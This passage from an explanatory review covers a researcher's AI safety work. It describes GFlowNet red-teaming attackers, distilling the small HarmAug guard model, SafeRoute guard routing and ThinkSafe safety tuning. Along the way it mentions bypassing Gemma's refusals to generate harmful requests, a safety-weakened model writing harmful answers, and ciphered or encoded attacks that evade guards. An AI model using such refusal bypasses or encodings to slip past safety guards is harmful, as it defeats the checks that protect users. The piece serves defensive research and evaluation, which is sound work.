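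Yun and colleagues then tested each method's attacks on a target that had been safety-tuned with the other's. The new attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target tuned on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target tuned on the new prompts. The abstract presents this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two figures come from attacks on different targets. Tuned targets' resistance to attacks from all the compared methods is a better guide to the practical benefit. Averaged over four models, targets tuned on GFlowNet prompts resisted 91.00% of these attacks, and those tuned on the new prompts resisted 99.71%.

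*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in the training loss and the reward. The team, from KAIST and the Korean company Naver, shares no authors with Lee's paper. They argued that Z is very hard to estimate when there are so many possible prompts, and that a bad estimate makes training unstable and can cause mode collapse. They also found that toxicity classifiers give some credit to gibberish, and that Lee's naturalness term kept the attacker too close to the reference model.

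Kwon and colleagues compared prompts in pairs to avoid estimating Z. In the three-prompt example, the first prompt should be 4/3 times as likely as the second, whatever the total reward is. They ignored pairs whose rewards were almost equal, since random variation in the target's responses could explain the difference. They also replaced the naturalness term with a cut-off that rejects a prompt if its least probable words are too improbable.

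Out of 1,024 prompts, Kwon and colleagues' attacker produced an average of 134 distinct successful attacks, while the GFlowNet averaged 17.67 with a similar overall success rate. Much of the gain came from the new naturalness rule. In a separate comparison using the original loss, the rule raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67, and comparing prompts in pairs then raised it to 108. Kwon and colleagues describe their baseline as a GFlowNet with trajectory balance and a replay buffer but don't mention the maximum-likelihood stage, so the comparison may understate what Lee's full method could do.

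## How did Lee make safety guard models cheaper?

As one defence, Lee's red-teaming paper proposed filtering a model's responses with a safety guard model. In October 2024, Lee and colleagues released HarmAug, a method for making such guards smaller and cheaper to run. Lee shared first authorship with Haebin Seong of Theori, a security company, and the co-authors included Yoshua Bengio.

### Too large for a phone

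The best guard models of the time had seven or eight billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 GB of memory. Phones such as the iPhone 15 and the Pixel 8 Pro have between 6 and 12 GB, and a single app can usually use only a small part of that.

Large guards are also expensive for developers, who call them repeatedly to score responses during automated red-teaming and have to retrain them when new kinds of attack appear.

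Knowledge distillation can shrink a guard model, but Lee and colleagues argued that the existing training data contained too few kinds of harmful request, so a small model trained on it would miss others. They used language models to write the missing examples and added these to the data.

### How HarmAug works

The training data came from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and responses labelled as harmful or harmless. HarmAug adds to it in four steps:

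1. Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a small language model from Google, writes 100,000 harmful requests. Its safety tuning made it refuse most of the time, so Lee and colleagues had to bypass the refusals.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes a refusal to each request, and a model with weakened safety training writes a harmful answer. A third copy of the request has no answer, so that the guard also learns to judge prompts alone.
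3. The teacher, Llama-Guard-3, labels all three versions. It marks a version as harmful if it estimates the probability of harm at more than 0.5.
4. The student, DeBERTa-v3-large, trains on the original and generated data together. It has 435 million parameters, about a twentieth of the teacher's eight billion.

DeBERTa reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate text. Lee and colleagues chose this type of model because a guard only has to make a yes-or-no decision. In their tests, DeBERTa outperformed Qwen2-Instruct, a slightly larger text-generating model trained on the same data.

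When they grouped the prompts by similarity, the original data formed 65 clusters and the augmented data formed 332. This suggests the augmented data was more varied, although larger collections often form more clusters. Adding requests helped less as their number approached 100,000, possibly because Gemma generated each one without access to its earlier ones and so produced repeats.

### The distillation loss

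The student learns from the teacher's judgement and from the label in the training data. Let p be the teacher's probability that an exchange is harmful, q the student's probability, and c the label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The loss is:

loss = (1 − λ) × KL(p ‖ q) + λ × BCE(c, q)

BCE(c, q) = −[c log q + (1 − c) log(1 − q)]

The KL term penalises the student when its predictions differ from the teacher's. The second term, binary cross-entropy, penalises it for giving the labelled answer a low probability. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Lee and colleagues set it to 0.5 to weight them equally.

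If the teacher gives a harmful exchange a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the KL term is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The cross-entropy is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, so the loss is about 0.37.

The student did best when Lee and colleagues rounded the teacher's probability to 0 or 1. The two terms are then identical for the generated examples, because the teacher labelled them. They differ only when the teacher disagrees with a WildGuardMix label, in which case their equal weights pull the student towards a probability of 0.5.

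### Accuracy and cost

F1 and AUPRC both measure a guard's accuracy by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the guard flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two at one decision threshold. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all thresholds.

The table gives averages over four benchmarks: OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat, HarmBench and the WildGuardMix test set. "Random word changes" is an older augmentation method that swaps, inserts and deletes words. WildGuard has no AUPRC because its software doesn't output probabilities.

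| Guard | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 0.7080 | 0.7720 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.7479 | n/a |
| DeBERTa, no augmentation | 435 million | 0.7274 | 0.7962 |
| DeBERTa, random word changes | 435 million | 0.7133 | 0.8161 |
| DeBERTa, prompts from Lee's GFlowNet method | 435 million | 0.7276 | 0.8050 |
| DeBERTa, HarmAug | 435 million | 0.7357 | 0.8362 |

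The small model trained with HarmAug had the highest AUPRC of any guard tested, and only WildGuard had a higher F1. But the small model beat its teacher even without augmentation, so the lack of varied examples hurt it less than Lee and colleagues had suggested. HarmAug raised its AUPRC by 0.04 and its F1 by less than 0.01.

Nearly all of the HarmAug model's lead over its teacher came from ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts to a chatbot, where its AUPRC was 0.7553 and the teacher's was 0.4823. The teacher was slightly better on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench.

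Much of HarmAug's advantage over the simpler method of randomly changing words depended on using Gemma as the generator. When Lee and colleagues replaced Gemma with each of five other language models, the average AUPRC fell to between 0.8122 and 0.8223, close to the 0.8161 from random word changes.

Running the distilled guard on the whole WildGuardMix test set cost $0.022 on a rented data-centre GPU, compared with $0.083 for Llama-Guard-3 and $0.180 for WildGuard. Its peak memory use was 3.37 GB, down from 28.82 GB for the teacher model.

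The student needed 0.6% of the teacher's arithmetic operations per token but took 25% as long to run. One possible reason for the gap is that DeBERTa, the student's architecture, can't use FlashAttention, a common technique for speeding up language models.

A peak of 3.37 GB is still a lot for one phone app, and these measurements don't show how the guard would run on a phone. Smaller versions of DeBERTa would fit more easily. With HarmAug, a version with 184 million parameters averaged an AUPRC of 0.8094, and one with 71 million averaged 0.7588, slightly below the teacher.

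### Using the small guard for red-teaming

Lee and colleagues also tested the guard as a source of rewards for the GFlowNet red-teaming method. They trained one attacker model with rewards from Llama-Guard-3 and another with rewards from the HarmAug model. Each attacker then wrote 1,024 prompts, and Llama-Guard-3 scored the target model's responses.

Using the smaller guard cut the attacker's training time from 17 hours 23 minutes to 9 hours 8 minutes. The attacker trained with the smaller guard produced more varied prompts than the one trained with Llama-Guard-3, but its average harmfulness score was lower, at 0.82 against 0.99. The score comparison favours Llama-Guard-3 because it supplied the reward for one attacker and then scored both.

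Two older small classifiers, RoBERTa-R4 and HateBERT, failed as rewards for red-teaming. Attacker models trained with them scored 0.84 during training but zero when Llama-Guard-3 evaluated the results. A small guard model is therefore useful for red-teaming only if its scores are close to those of a reliable one.

### Unfamiliar attacks

The HarmAug model and its teacher, Llama-Guard-3, both detected many known attacks, but each had an AUPRC below 0.5 on CipherChat, a set of harmful requests and responses written in cipher. Lee and colleagues then trained each guard for 200 more steps on a mixture of CipherChat and WildGuardMix examples. The small guard's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on CipherChat and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. Llama-Guard-3 still did poorly, and its 200 steps took about twice as long.

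A small guard is thus quicker to retrain against a new attack, but someone has to notice the attack first. High scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a guard will handle an attack in an unfamiliar form. CipherChat contains only 25 pairs, all encoded the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that the retrained guard would recognise a different encoding.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another lightweight guard, which caught only 7% of encoded prompts unless a separate step decoded them first. The guard also missed all 60 examples of an attack called DrAttack at its normal threshold of 0.25, but at 0.03 it caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. Developers can therefore fix some such gaps without retraining, but they would still need to know about an attack to choose the right decoder or threshold.

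### Release and outside tests

Lee and colleagues released the code, the guard and the generated data. They say in their ethics statement that a cheaper guard would be accessible to organisations with limited infrastructure and would reduce the environmental impact of running large models. The statement doesn't discuss the risks of publishing a large set of harmful requests or a way to make a safety-tuned model write them, although the one in Lee's earlier red-teaming paper did warn about misuse.

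Other developers can now use the guard through a software library from Mozilla.ai, whose documentation page *harm guard* lists the HarmAug model as supported. The default threshold is 0.5, as in the paper, and users can lower it to catch borderline content or raise it to reduce false alarms.

In an outside test in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), the HarmAug model was more accurate than Llama-Guard-3 on HarmBench (84.73% against 74.50%) and had a higher F1 score on ToxicChat (59.4 against 47.5). But it also wrongly flagged more harmless prompts (7.2% against 4.4%).

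*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guards using 79,331 samples and found that larger guards are not always better. A guard with four billion parameters had the highest recall, 83.97%, ahead of guards with 12 billion and 20 billion, though recall doesn't count false alarms.

### SafeRoute

HarmAug replaces a large guard with a small one. In February 2025, Lee, Lee and colleagues proposed *SafeRoute*, which keeps both and uses the large one only when it is likely to correct a mistake by the small one. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of ACL 2025.

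They used two guards from Meta, Llama-Guard-3-1B and Llama-Guard-3-8B. In one example, a user asks how to hide a body in a video game and a chatbot answers. The small guard classified the exchange as harmful, while the large guard correctly classified it as safe.

On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.6702 and the large guard 0.7054. The large guard was right and the small guard wrong on just 5.09% of inputs. A perfect router would send only those inputs to the large guard and reach an F1 of 0.8101. It would beat the large guard alone because it would keep the small guard's correct answers where the large guard is wrong. No real router can match this, since it would need to know the right answers in advance.

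To train a real router, Lee and colleagues ran both guards on labelled examples. They marked an example as "hard" if the small guard was wrong and the large guard was right, and "easy" otherwise. Because hard examples were scarce, they again augmented the data, using a language model to write seven paraphrases of each example.

The router is a small neural network that reads the small guard's internal representation of the input. The small guard must therefore process every input, even those that go on to the large guard. Suppose it costs one-eighth as much as the large guard, roughly in line with their sizes, and one input in ten goes to the large guard. With the large guard's cost per input as the unit, the average cost is:

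0.125 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.225

This is less than a quarter of the cost of using the large guard for every input, ignoring the router's small cost. With these figures, routing saves money if fewer than 87.5% of inputs go to the large guard.

SafeRoute was better on average at picking out the hard inputs than a simpler rule that uses the large guard whenever the small one is uncertain. The small guard's uncertainty doesn't show whether the large guard would do any better. In Lee and colleagues' tests on six benchmarks, SafeRoute had an average F1 of 0.4964, against 0.3465 for the uncertainty rule. With IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B as the large guard, the scores were 0.5271 and 0.3649. The uncertainty rule did better on one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, whichever large guard was used.

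With Llama-Guard-3-8B as the large guard, SafeRoute detected harmful content about as well as the large guard alone and added less delay than any uncertainty-based rule. With Granite-Guardian, it was still faster than those rules on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, but some of them improved accuracy slightly more. The router also still makes many mistakes, with an F1 near 0.5 for finding hard inputs.

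Lee and colleagues proved a limit on how much those mistakes can matter:

average loss with SafeRoute ≤ average loss with a perfect router + M × √(probability of a wrong choice)

M measures the typical gap between the two guards' losses. If the router's error rate fell from 4% to 1%, the last term would halve, since √0.04 is 0.2 and √0.01 is 0.1.

The router has no information from the large guard. Adding that information improved accuracy in early experiments but made the system slower than using the large guard alone. Routing also can't help when an attack evades both guards, as CipherChat did with the HarmAug model and its teacher. Because the large guard must remain available, SafeRoute is better suited to servers than to phones.

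### Later safety work

Lee's later safety papers cover other kinds of models. dblp lists Lee as sixth of eight authors on *HoliSafe*, a June 2025 paper on the safety of models that process images as well as text. Lee's Google Scholar list also includes *T-MAP* (2026), on red-teaming models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

Lee's main safety paper since SafeRoute is ThinkSafe, in which a reasoning model writes its own safety-tuning data and a guard model filters it. The guard runs only during training, so it adds no computation to later conversations. Lee and colleagues tested ThinkSafe on models with up to eight billion parameters. The error score in the table is the average of four percentages: harmful responses on three benchmarks and wrong refusals on XSTest. Lower error scores and higher reasoning scores are better.

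| Model | Error score before | Error score after | Reasoning before (%) | Reasoning after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 5.05 | 74.47 | 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 4.50 | 76.08 | 78.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.24 | 42.20 | 53.77 | 57.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 29.46 | 69.18 | 69.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.11 | 19.09 | 67.68 | 67.57 |

The larger Qwen3 models became much safer than the 0.6-billion-parameter version, while the smallest DeepSeek model improved only modestly. On the largest DeepSeek model, a rival method called STAR-1, which learns from a larger teacher model, had a lower error score of 13.59 but reduced the reasoning score to 64.51%.

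ThinkSafe depends on the refusal instruction that it adds to harmful prompts when generating training data. Without it, Qwen3-8B's error score after training was 21.3, slightly worse than before. In that test, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed the guard. This removed most of the prompts that the model most needed to learn from. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing (0.5⁵), compared with 59% for one that it answers safely 90% of the time (0.9⁵).

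Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with on-policy self-distillation, in which the model keeps producing new answers during training and a fixed copy of it corrects them. On Qwen3-0.6B, self-distillation had a slightly better error score than ThinkSafe (28.9 vs. 29.65) and better reasoning (45.7% vs. 43.97%), but it took 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took about three. Adding a penalty to ThinkSafe for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts lowered the error score to 26.4 and raised reasoning to 45.5%, in under three and a half hours.

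Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and checked responses for harm in these tests, so the results may miss harmful responses that it fails to detect. A different guard model, WildGuard, checked for wrong refusals. The tests covered only single prompts, not longer conversations or models that use tools. Lee and colleagues add that the method may fail on a model with no earlier safety training, which might have no knowledge of harm to draw on.
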